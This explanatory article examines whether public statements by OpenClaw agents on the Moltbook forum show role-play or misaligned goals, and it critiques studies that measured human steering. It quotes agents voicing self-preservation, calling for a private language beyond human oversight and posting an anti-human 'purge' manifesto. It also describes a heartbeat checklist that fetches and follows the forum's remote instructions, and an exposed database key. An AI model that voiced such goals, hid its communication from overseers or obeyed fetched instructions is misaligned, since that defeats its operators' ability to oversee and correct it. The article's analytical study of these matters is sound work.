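# Role-play by public AI agents mistaken for misaligned goals

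## What separates an agent playing a part from an agent with a goal?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act repeatedly, such as by browsing the web, running code or posting on a forum. In their public writing during 2026, agents founded religions, called for private languages, asked for independence and insulted humanity. Much of this happened on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January. Some observers concluded that the agents had formed hostile goals. Others saw role-play, meaning output that continues a character that somebody had set up or the model had learned from text. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a selection of the forum's posts, put Moltbook on the line between "AIs imitating a social network" and "AIs actually having a social network".

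The wording of a post rarely shows whether an agent is playing a part or pursuing a goal, since very different causes can produce the same sentence. Knowing what text was in the model's context and how it got there helps more.

### How a language model continues text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This gives a conditional distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_n)$, where $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ is the text so far, or context. Developers train the model on an enormous body of human writing to make its predictions as accurate as they can. To produce text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Because each draw involves chance, the same context can lead to different texts.

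*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two steps that turn this loop into a conversation. Software alternates the model's text with the user's, and an opening passage, invisible to the user, describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would reply. Commercial developers add fine-tuning, which is further training on feedback from people or from another model. After that, the model tends to play the friendly assistant by default, even without a description. A description can still replace this default character, and the replacement needn't be a person. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* lists a thermostat and a hobbit among the possibilities.

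### One wake-up of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is free software for running a personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under another name. It runs continuously on a machine belonging to its operator, the person who sets up the agent, writes its instructions and can prompt it at any time. The operator talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar app, and an outside model such as Claude or GPT generates the text.

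That model retains nothing from one session to the next. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a Northeastern University group that runs several of these agents, explains how plain text files make up for this. OpenClaw pastes many of them into the system prompt, the text that comes before everything else the model receives.

One of the files, SOUL.md, holds the persona prompt, which describes the character the model is to play. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Requests for opinions, preferences and disagreement follow, and the template ends with an invitation for the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is. Another version of the template, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md*, includes a request for care with emails, tweets and anything else public.

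The other parts are more practical, and OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains how they fit together. MEMORY.md holds notes from earlier sessions. A skill file, SKILL.md, contains instructions for using a particular service. The system prompt lists only each skill's name, description and location, so the model has to request the full text when it needs it. Tools are actions the model can request, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. OpenClaw executes each request and adds the result to the context. The system prompt also includes a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight, which OpenClaw's documentation describes as advisory. Hard limits have to come from permissions and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code).

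The agent also has a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at set intervals to act without a new human prompt. This is how an assistant that normally answers email comes to post on a forum.

An operator can sign such an agent up for Moltbook by sending it the address of the site's skill file. According to Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), the agent downloads the file, registers an account and sends back a link, and the operator confirms ownership with a post on X. The file also contains an entry for the agent to add to HEARTBEAT.md, its wake-up checklist: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, fetch further instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. *Form Without Function* (2026) records a version with a 30-minute interval.

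The next day's wake-up then runs roughly as follows, going by OpenClaw's documentation of the heartbeat from spring 2026.

1. The timer fires, by default every 30 minutes. Nobody has typed anything.
2. OpenClaw assembles the context: the system prompt with the persona, memory and checklist, plus, unless the operator has changed the setting, the conversation history of the main session, which can come to about 100,000 tokens. In the place where a user's message would normally go, it puts a standing instruction: "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists (workspace context). Follow it strictly."
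3. The model continues this text. The checklist has a Moltbook entry and enough time has passed, so the likely continuation is a request to fetch Moltbook's instructions. OpenClaw fetches them and adds them to the context.
4. Those instructions direct the agent to the forum's feed, and posts by other agents enter the context.
5. The model may now write a comment or a post of its own. OpenClaw sends it to Moltbook, where it appears under the agent's name.
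6. The model records the time of the visit and finishes with a fixed phrase meaning that nothing needs attention. OpenClaw strips out the phrase and drops what remains if it is short. On the default settings it delivers no message to the operator in any case, who may learn of the post only by looking at the forum.

OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs (OpenClaw, *Heartbeat migration*), but standard setup still creates a check that normally runs every 30 minutes.

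That post was spontaneous only in the sense that no person asked for it at that moment. The context was hardly neutral, since it included a request to have opinions, a checklist entry about taking part, a feed of other agents' posts and possibly weeks of the operator's own conversation. A copy of Moltbook's skill file on the registry ClawHub also encourages agents to post "when inspired" and to "be the friend who shows up".

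*When Agents Talk* (2026), a security analysis of the forum, concludes that a Moltbook agent works more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor, because a human author's files determine its beliefs, manner and topics. This describes the configuration fairly but slightly overstates the human author's role. The paper also says that some operators probably give their agents wide latitude, and an agent can edit its own files. Bau Lab reports that a new agent is generic but after a week has opinions about AI identity and a running feud with a sibling agent. Flux, one of the agents on the lab's page, began in a conversation with another agent, without the usual human setup. A persona prompt may therefore come from the operator, whoever wrote OpenClaw's template, or earlier edits by the model itself.

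### What a model does when it writes "I"

An agent that posts "I don't want to be switched off" may be playing a character, on the account Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds gave in a 2023 *Nature* paper. The training text contains many characters who refer to themselves, and nearly all are human, with bodies to protect and deaths to fear. A model that continues human-like dialogue will therefore produce an "I" with those attributes. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Machines that turn on people to save themselves are common in science fiction, so a model has plenty of material for the part.

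The part can also change as the text grows. Everything after the short opening description extends or overwrites it, so a user can steer the model into a new character without meaning to. The feed on Moltbook could presumably have the same effect.

Shanahan and colleagues think that even "playing a character" suggests too much commitment, as if an actor had studied a role in advance. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a model to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks for the answer. The model names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. Each answer had narrowed the set of possible objects, but the model had never settled on one. They describe characters in the same way, as a distribution over possible speakers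 (a "superposition") from which every reply is a sample. On this view, a user who provokes a chatbot into threats has not uncovered its true self, because the underlying model is "role-play all the way down" and has no authentic voice.

The role-play framing is a proposal about vocabulary, and Shanahan and colleagues present it as one. Shanahan's later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), notes that the framing permits anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". The framing does not show that any particular post was role-play.

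The 2023 paper's account also covers less than people sometimes assume, because it is about base models, meaning models before fine-tuning. The paper calls the effect of fine-tuning on its account "unclear" and allows that the distinction between a model and its characters may start to break down in fine-tuned models. It cites an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which some fine-tuning on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often, but it still does not take that desire literally. The focus on base models matters because the agents on Moltbook typically run on fine-tuned models. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that simple mimicry explains fine-tuned assistants less well than base models, because the assistants show a steadiness and purpose instead of drifting between voices and personalities.

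Explaining a harmful agent's behavior as role-play does not make the agent safe. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent playing at self-preservation can do real damage if it has the password to a bank account.

### A goal, defined by behaviour

In behavioural terms, an agent has a goal if it pursues the same outcome when the wording, the character and the setting change, and finds new means when something blocks the old ones. This definition avoids questions about consciousness, which tend to stall arguments about whether an agent "really" wants something. The goal is misaligned if the outcome conflicts with what the agent's developers and its operator intend.

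Each condition rules out another explanation. If a change of wording makes the behaviour disappear, a suggestive phrase probably caused it. If the behaviour disappears when the operator replaces SOUL.md with a bland file, it came from the persona. If it appears on Moltbook but never in the agent's email work, it looks like a habit of the forum. The condition about new means rules out routine, as when an agent posts a manifesto every four hours because of a line in its checklist and does nothing else when Moltbook is offline.

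The definition resembles how psychologists describe goal-directed behaviour in people. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the usual hallmarks, including behaviour consistent with the goal, attention to relevant information, resistance to distraction, and persistence. It also warns that AI safety research often equates goal-directedness with a propensity to achieve a goal, which confuses it with ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a related problem for any purely behavioural test, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill. The definition could therefore miss an agent that schemes incompetently.

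An agent playing a persona can work past one obstacle after another, and its behaviour fails the definition of a goal only because it ends when the character does. A model's default character is harder to classify, because it comes from training and appears almost everywhere. If a model is helpful under nearly every persona and in every kind of task, and tries another way when its first attempt at helping fails, then helpfulness is arguably one of its goals. The same would apply to a harmful tendency that training had fixed just as firmly, even if it were called a role.

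### Five explanations for one post

Here is an invented Moltbook post: "My human closes the laptop and I stop existing. We need a language he can't read." At least five different histories could have produced a post like this.

- A person wrote it. Posting takes an account and a key, and registration, according to *Form Without Function*, takes a single request without authentication. *When Agents Talk* reports that people bypassed the forum's agent verification to run spam campaigns.
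- A person asked for it. The operator told the agent to write something about machine freedom that would get attention, and the model obliged.
- A persona prompt implied it. SOUL.md describes a proud, secretive machine that resents its owner. It never mentions languages or laptops, but the post is what such a character would write.
- The model imitated familiar text unasked. The persona file is bland or missing. The context, however, is a forum for machines with a feed full of posts about consciousness, and in the stories the model trained on, machines who find themselves alone together often talk like this.
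- The agent pursues a goal. It is trying to escape its operator's oversight, and the post is one means among several.

The post's wording is identical in all five cases, but the explanations predict different behavior beyond the post. If the agent is pursuing a goal, it should show signs of the same effort in other work and when playing other characters, and it should try again if the post is deleted. A persona might also lead to further action, but that should stop when the operator replaces the persona file. If a person typed the post, the post is not evidence of what the agent will do.

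Real cases will often combine explanations. For example, an operator may ask for something edgy, and the model may fill in the details from science fiction. The line between asking and implying is also blurry, since a persona prompt is a kind of instruction. The four explanations without a goal start out more plausible because they require only mechanisms that everyone agrees exist. That is a reason to check them before concluding that an agent has a goal of its own, but it doesn't rule out such a goal.

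The word "emergent" adds to the confusion because researchers often use it loosely for any pattern that nobody designed. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) applies it in its subtitle to a learning community on the forum. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* applies it to a simulation in which ten copies of one model started with no personalities or memories and came to behave differently from one another over 100 steps. Neither use implies hostility. Emergent misalignment is a technical term for the laboratory finding that training a model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated matters. The finding concerns changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither editing SOUL.md nor reading a feed full of manifestos changes the weights. A post can therefore surprise the agent's operator,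 the post's readers and the model's developers, and so count as emergent in the loose sense, without being a result of emergent misalignment.

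## What did agents on Moltbook say, and what was concluded from it?

Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he had installed OpenClaw on a new Mac mini and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg in tribute to Meta's chief executive. He described the forum he wanted to the agent, and they built it together. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as wanting a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind".

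Within five days the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents. That number was unreliable because one security researcher had told his agent to register a million accounts. A cryptocurrency called MOLT, which launched alongside the forum, rose more than 1,800% in a day, so some people had a financial interest in the attention.

On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anybody take over any agent's account, and Moltbook went offline for repairs. In February it added a garbled maths problem about lobsters to keep humans out, though a person could have an AI solve it. Meta bought the forum on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and said the team would join its Superintelligence Labs. Moltbook has stayed open, and in June it claimed about 2.9 million registered agents and listed roughly 207,000 as "human-verified".

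Most of the alarm, and most of the debunking, came in the first two weeks.

### The posts that caused alarm

**The Church of Molt.** *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found posts about this religion in an archive of the forum, the earliest from 29 January. That post announced that the church was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain." The religion took the name Crustafarianism, from OpenClaw's lobster theme, and soon had a website and a scripture called the Book of Molt. The Common Reader's *Moltbook* lists its five tenets: memory is sacred, the shell is mutable, "Serve without subservience", "The heartbeat is prayer" and "Context is consciousness". Much of this describes OpenClaw's own machinery in religious terms.

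A user called rk said that rk's agent had started the religion's section of the forum "while I slept". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, repeated the claim in his tour of Moltbook with the condition "if they're telling the truth". Li's earliest post went up at 20:40 UTC, which is mid-afternoon in New York and before dawn in Beijing, so we can't use the timestamp to check the claim unless we know where rk was. Even if rk was asleep and didn't type the post by hand, rk could have given the agent instructions before going to bed.

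On the forum Hacker News, an anonymous commenter thought it more plausible that the owner had registered the domain, built the page and given the agent "very specific instructions for how to act". Another replied that an agent with access to a cloud account could have done all of it alone. Both commenters were guessing. Li also suspects a human author, because the account posted at irregular times and the announcement is absurd and oddly specific. The announcement's style is weak evidence, because language models readily write absurd and oddly specific parody. The posts and the church existed, but it is unknown how much of them rk asked for.

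A post titled "The humans are screenshotting us" appeared in Moltbook's general section, from an account whose name The Common Reader gives as Eudamon. The text is much calmer than the title, which sounds like a complaint from a group under surveillance and which Platformer described as one. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reports that the post responds to people on X who had compared the forum to Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. "We're not scary," the agent wrote. "We're just building." The post seems sinister only if the title is read without the text. An agent with web access could have found the Skynet comparisons itself, or its operator could have passed them on.

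Some agents proposed an "agent-only language", an idea Platformer traces to the screenshotting post. Futurism quotes agents who wanted to talk "without human oversight". Of all the ideas on Moltbook, this one had the clearest connection to safety, because a private language would stop people from following what agents say to each other. Alexander pointed out that when agents have to communicate in something like an ordinary chat channel, people can read along and catch misbehaviour early.

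However, the best-known examples were unreliable. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist, as Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reported on 2 February. Reason (2026) adds that the proposal for agents to create their own language came from a bot whose owner was marketing an AI-to-AI messaging app.

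In The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Stewart suggested that people had written some of the viral posts or at least directed them. A commercial motive doesn't prove that the owner typed the words, and Stewart didn't claim it did.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a related post that called for spaces hidden from humans. Its author complained, "Every time we coordinate, we perform for a public audience." According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post. It may have been one of Stewart's three.

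An account named "evil" published "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", the most openly hostile text of the week. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, it called humans a "failure" and "made of rot and greed", and promised to end "the age of humans". The technology investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot of it. The post seems to have been real and popular, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the forum's top posts in *Welcome to Moltbook* on 31 January and summed up one of them, probably the manifesto, as "Hey baby, wanna kill all humans?"

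Nobody appears to have established who ran the account or what its persona file contained. The name "evil" suggests that someone chose the character before the first post, although an agent can also choose its own username. It is easy to get an agent to write such a post. Daily Dot describes an X user who posted screenshots of himself telling his bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity". He concluded that everything on Moltbook was fake, but he had shown only that one person could order one such post.

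The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* described an agent that had "filed a lawsuit" against its human for emotional distress and unpaid overtime. An agent can easily post that it has filed a lawsuit without having done so, and no court filing has appeared in the coverage.

The prediction market Polymarket offered a contract on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February. Yellow's *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* took its price of about 45 cents to mean a 45% chance. Struct, a site that displays such trades, shows $663,000 of volume and late trades at 99.9 cents for "Yes", which suggests traders were confident that something would meet the contract's generous terms. A suit that a person filed on an agent's behalf qualified if it named the agent as plaintiff, even if the court threw it out. Anyone who held "Yes" shares could therefore profit by filing one, so even a genuine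 court record would show very little about what an agent wanted.

### What observers concluded

Alexander published his tour on 30 January, when the most upvoted post described a routine coding job and the second was a complaint, in Chinese, about losing memories when software compresses the context. He had asked his own agent to take part, and it wrote comments much like the others, which convinced him that the forum was "not trivially made-up". He supposed that some operators told their agents to post whatever they liked, others set a topic, and some supplied the exact words, so any especially interesting post might have started with a human. He called the agents' output the work of "a bizarre and beautiful new lifeform" but made no claim about consciousness. His test of one agent on one forum is modest evidence, though few of the people with strong opinions had run such a test.

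Karpathy first called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" means a sudden, self-sustaining acceleration in AI.) By 2 February he was calling it "a dumpster fire" and advising people not to run the software on their own computers. Huamani and others reported this as a reversal, but it was only a partial one. Karpathy had changed his mind about the forum's quality and security. In a follow-up that Zvi reproduces, he conceded that he might be "overhyping" what was on the site that day, but not "large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle". None of these remarks attributed hostile goals to the agents.

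The same is true of the most repeated comment, in which Elon Musk called this "just the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence. His next sentence, which Daily Dot includes, was about the scale of future technology, specifically how little of the Sun's power humanity uses. The New York Post, by contrast, ran the headline "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall".

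Simon Willison, a programmer, had called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet, but he did not mean to endorse the agents' plotting. Within days he told the New York Times that the content was "complete slop", though also evidence that agents had become much more capable. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison quotes the newspaper's description of him as entertained by bots that coaxed one another into talking like machines from a classic science fiction novel.

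Zvi first looked on 31 January, a day after Alexander's tour, and found the forum in a worse state than Alexander had. Cryptocurrency promotions filled much of the top of the page, alongside posts by agents declaring themselves the forum's rightful rulers. "None of this looks weird," he wrote; it looked "normal and imitative and performative". He still thought most of the activity was real, in that agents do produce this kind of thing, though any single viral post might be staged. He called the popularity of the kill-all-humans post "not an especially good sign for alignment", a milder and more careful concern than believing that the agents were plotting.

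The firmest dismissal came from MIT Technology Review, which on 6 February called Moltbook "peak AI theater". *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the article's judgement that even the posts bots had written were "more puppetry than autonomy". It also quotes Cobus Greyling, a software executive, who told the magazine that "nothing happens without explicit human direction." Greyling was right about setup, but his statement is too strong as a description of each post, because the heartbeat let agents post without a human prompting them each time. In May, *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first 12 days, concluded that Moltbook was a "harmless slopocalypse", with some reservations about rare but serious risks.

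### Three claims in one

Much of the argument went wrong because people treated three claims as one: that the agents acted without prompting, that they were conscious, and that they had hostile goals. When an agent writes a post on its scheduled heartbeat, no human is secretly writing it, but the post isn't evidence of an inner life either. Tech Brew (2026) left out this possibility when it asked whether the world was witnessing "emergent AI consciousness or just very online theater".

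Whether a human prompted what an agent said varies from post to post. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* quotes an interview in which Schlicht said that a bot would most likely hear of Moltbook through a message from its human, but this doesn't establish who chose the content of any given post.

Whether the agents are conscious is harder to determine, and their posts are a poor way to study it. Alexander asked his agent whether its comments were genuine, and it answered that they were "not purely performative" but that it couldn't be certain what lay underneath. He observed that this answer needs interpreting as much as the comments did. Zvi remarked that we should expect AIs to conclude that they are conscious, which makes their saying so less informative.

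Of the three, only hostile goals are at issue here, and they don't depend on consciousness. An agent could be conscious and friendly, or could pursue a harmful outcome without experiencing anything. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Zvi quotes, thought that for many questions it was enough that the agents behaved as if they had wants and goals. But a manifesto is very little behaviour from which to infer a goal.

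Tracing one post to a person doesn't rule out hostile goals in the other agents. Stewart, who did more than most to debunk the viral screenshots, told The Verge in the same interview that AI scheming is "a real thing that we should care about".

The evidence is also weakest for what caused the most alarm. The Church of Molt, which has a website and scripture, is the best candidate for sustained work without supervision, but its most worrying tenet is that an agent should serve without being servile. The purge manifesto is the clearest statement of hostility, and almost nothing is known about the account that posted it. Most people saw the manifesto as a screenshot, which doesn't show the prompt that preceded it or what the agent did next.

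## How common was alarming content on Moltbook, and how much of it did people steer?

Posts openly hostile to humans made up less than 1% of what appeared on Moltbook in its first weeks. In *Agents in the Wild*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword search over 137,485 posts from the forum's first nine days. They found 646 anti-human posts (0.47%) and 13,644 pro-human ones (9.92%), a ratio of about 1 to 21. Ning Li used a different collection covering fourteen days and found that anti-human content made up 0.43% before Moltbook's shutdown at the start of February and 0.06% after the forum came back.

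Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. At Li's rate, around 185 of those would have been hostile, a small share that would still have given people on X plenty to screenshot.

### What the counts measure

Keyword searches are crude. Li's list for anti-human content includes "obsolete" and "humans are", so it would catch a complaint about obsolete software and miss a threat that used none of the listed terms. Zhang and colleagues say that much of the anti-human material was satire. Spam also lowers the percentages. *Form Without Function*, which covers a longer period of 40 days, finds that automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens made up 64% of Moltbook's general section. That section held 63% of all posts, so these messages were about 40% of the total. If spam was as common in the early weeks, excluding it would raise the 0.47% figure to about 0.8%.

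Tone classifiers gave similar results. Brach and colleagues ran two on posts from the first 12 days. One rated 13.9% of posts negative, 19.5% positive and the rest neutral. The other found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 posts, or 0.03%. A calm proposal to remove humanity might well be rated neutral, so these numbers are better evidence of the posts' tone than of the agents' intentions.

Wider definitions produce much larger numbers. *Form Without Function* started with 44,376 posts that two experts had labelled by hand, then gave each remaining post and comment the label of the examples it most resembled. It classed 27.6% of items as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The largest class, "manipulative" (17.3%), combines anti-human rhetoric with flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. The malicious class is largely about scams. Ten accounts produced a fifth of the material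 in the three classes. The 27.6% figure is compatible with the figure of under 1% for anti-human posts, because the two studies counted different things.

Vote counts are doubtful evidence that agents liked hostile posts. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts (their term for manipulation attempts, hidden instructions, anti-human rhetoric and the like) averaged 309 points, against 51 for ordinary posts. But the four highest-scoring posts account for more than half of the attack-post average, and their scores are hard to believe. The top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, and the next three all urged agents to awaken or break free. Another popular post contained working code for cheating the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. *Form Without Function*, whose collection runs to 9 March, records a maximum of 7,858 upvotes for any post.

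The accounts behind the scores are suspicious too. SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan wrote the second, third and fourth of those posts. Li independently picked out the same three accounts and a fourth, WinWard, because the four together had written 32% of all comments in the first part of the data. Almost all of those comments with a readable timestamp were posted on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person was running a script, though the comments were more varied than usual, which could also mean several operators. Either way, the most successful calls for machine liberation on Moltbook probably came from a spam operation.

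The Church of Molt was smaller than its fame suggests. Zhang and colleagues counted 153 Crustafarian posts and 51 subscribers.

### How people could steer a post

People could steer content most directly by writing posts themselves. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got onto the forum by copying the terminal commands from Moltbook's instructions for agents, and nothing there distinguished him from a bot.

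Until the repairs in early February, a person could also post as somebody else's agent. The security firm Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Anyone with the key could read and change the site's live data, which included login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. 404 Media reported the same flaw on 31 January. It is unknown how many people used it, so an agent's name on an early post is weak evidence that the agent wrote it.

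Wiz also found that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. *Form Without Function* found that nearly every X account linked to an agent controlled exactly one, and concluded that there were no bot farms. However, 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could easily have opened many of them. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names and duplicate text, in 13.7% of agents. In the largest case, the same token message appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

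Prompting an agent directly leaves even less trace, since the agent then posts from its own account in the usual way.

Moltbook steered every agent that installed its skill file. Li quotes three suggested topics from the file: something the agent had helped its human with that day, a request for advice on a tricky problem, and "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Only 2.46% of posts contained phrases that closely matched these suggestions, but the file probably influenced more posts than that. The phrase "my human", which Li also traces to the file, appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown, and a discussion of agent life can easily turn to memory or consciousness without using the file's wording. None of the three topics calls for hostility, so the file explains the introspective posts better than the manifestos.

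*Form Without Function* provides better evidence that such files mattered, because its researchers recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and compared behaviour before and after each change. Every example post in those files used the general section, which received 63% of posts. After a new rule limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average newcomer's first-day activity fell by 88%. The number of posts per day fell by 48% after the heartbeat checklist gained the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" around 1 March. The cause of that last fall is less certain, because posting had surged a few days earlier after a different change, and no comparison group kept the old file.

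Gentler advice had little effect. The skill file had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but 97% of comments received no upvotes. After upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Some traits, such as a flattering tone, stayed the same through every revision, which the paper attributes to the underlying models.

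### Li's timing test

Li used the timing of posts to try to identify which agents had human help. The heartbeat brings an agent back to Moltbook on a schedule, originally every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. Regular gaps between posts should therefore indicate that an agent was running on its own, and irregular gaps that a person was prompting it.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, or CoV, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean:

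$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

The coefficient of variation (CoV) divides the standard deviation by the mean, which makes fast and slow posters comparable. An agent that leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours between posts has a mean gap of 4.0 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so its CoV is about 0.04. An agent that leaves gaps of 0.5, 11, 1 and 3.5 hours has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 4.2, so its CoV is about 1.05.

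Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the time between posts for every author with at least five posts, ignoring comments and gaps under a second. Of 9,838 authors, 15.3% counted as autonomous (CoV below 0.5), 29.9% as mixed (0.5 to 1.0) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1.0).

Li then traced six viral themes. For each one, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest matching post, looked up its author's CoV and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown. Li classed a theme as "likely human-seeded" if its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share of content fell by more than half. Themes that matched the skill file formed a separate class.

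| Theme | First author's timing | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold (10.2% to 4.0%) | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold (0.51% to 0.18%) | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human content | Mixed (0.881) | 7.2-fold (0.43% to 0.06%) | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold (17.2% to 4.4%) | Suggested by the platform |
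| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold (0.75% to 0.48%) | Mixed |

Li's conclusion is that the viral narratives were "overwhelmingly human-driven", and that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent.

### Why the test shows less than it claims

The statement about clearly autonomous agents is true but uninformative. Only four of the six first authors had a usable score. Of all classified authors, 15.3% were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous author about half the time ($0.847^4 \approx 0.51$). Three of the four scored first authors were above 1.0, compared with about two expected by chance.

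Being first to use a keyword is also weak evidence that an account started a theme. Thousands of agents with similar models and the same skill file could start writing about consciousness independently. The earliest consciousness post Li found discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li took this as a sign of careful human composition, but language models can easily write such posts. The first anti-human post in the trace may not be the purge manifesto by the account "evil", since the search picked up whichever post matched the keywords first.

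The only remaining evidence that people steered the anti-human theme is its fall after the shutdown, because its first author's CoV of 0.881 is in the mixed band. An agent that nobody prompts can get such a score. For example, an agent might wake every four hours and have a one-in-four chance of posting each time, depending on what it finds in the feed. The gaps between its posts follow a geometric distribution, for which the CoV is $\sqrt{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance of posting. With $p = 0.25$, the CoV is 0.87. The first author may not have been such an agent, but the score fits one about as well as it fits a person.

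The fall has several possible explanations. All six themes declined, including "my human", and Li attributes that theme's decline to a disruption to the platform's suggestions, not to the absence of human prompting. Promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% over the same break, which left a smaller share of the forum for everything else. The novelty may also have worn off. The anti-human theme had by far the steepest decline, so something specific may have affected it, but the timing data don't show what.

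A more basic problem is that the shutdown may have inflated the CoV scores. Li's description of the method mentions removing gaps under one second but not the gap that the shutdown left in every returning agent's record. If that gap stayed in the data, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fourteen days, apart from the 44-hour outage, would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its CoV would be 1.02, which would put it in the human-influenced group despite its regular schedule. A shorter record, with 20 four-hour gaps and the outage, would give a CoV of 1.44.

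Li's figures fit this worry, although they don't prove it. In three-day windows after the restart, 48% and then 39% of authors counted as autonomous, against 15.3% over the full period. Li points out that short windows make any agent look steadier, so the outage may explain only part of the difference. Moltbook also changed its heartbeat from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to *Form Without Function*. An agent that followed both schedules, with ten four-hour gaps and then forty half-hour gaps, would get a CoV of 1.17.

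### The shutdown as a check

Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin and therefore no direct measure of how often the method was right. The main check uses the shutdown, after which Moltbook reset every agent's key and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasons that people who were actively prompting their agents would notice and return first. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% "overall". Li does not reconcile the 36.9% with the paper's 54.8%.

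Elsewhere the same paper gives the opposite account, attributing the high autonomous share on 3–6 February to heartbeat agents that "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators did. The two percentages could both be correct, since one covers six hours and the other three days, but the explanations conflict because if every key was reset, every agent needed a person. The check may also be circular, because an agent that posted before the shutdown and again right after it has a long gap in its record, which alone could make it look irregular.

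Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li's introduction puts it on 1 February, but the methods section has it running from about 17:35 UTC on 31 January to about 13:25 on 3 February. That is about 68 hours, and the stated length of 44 hours fits only a start on 1 February. Yet Li also reports 101 comments by the four suspected spam accounts on 2 February, when the forum should have been offline all day. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI coding tools and warns that errors may remain.

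Other checks in the paper did not support the timing score. Signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language or reports of a completed task, had no significant association with timing (P = 0.20), and neither did the characteristics of the owners' X accounts (P = 0.42). Li interprets this as evidence that each signal captures a different aspect of human influence. That is possible, but the results would look the same if the timing score didn't measure human influence very well. The method also does not cover the 82% of authors who posted fewer than five times. The version dated 12 February extended an earlier ten-day analysis and excluded comments from the calculation. Li says these changes raised the human-influenced share, so the headline figure depends a good deal on such choices.

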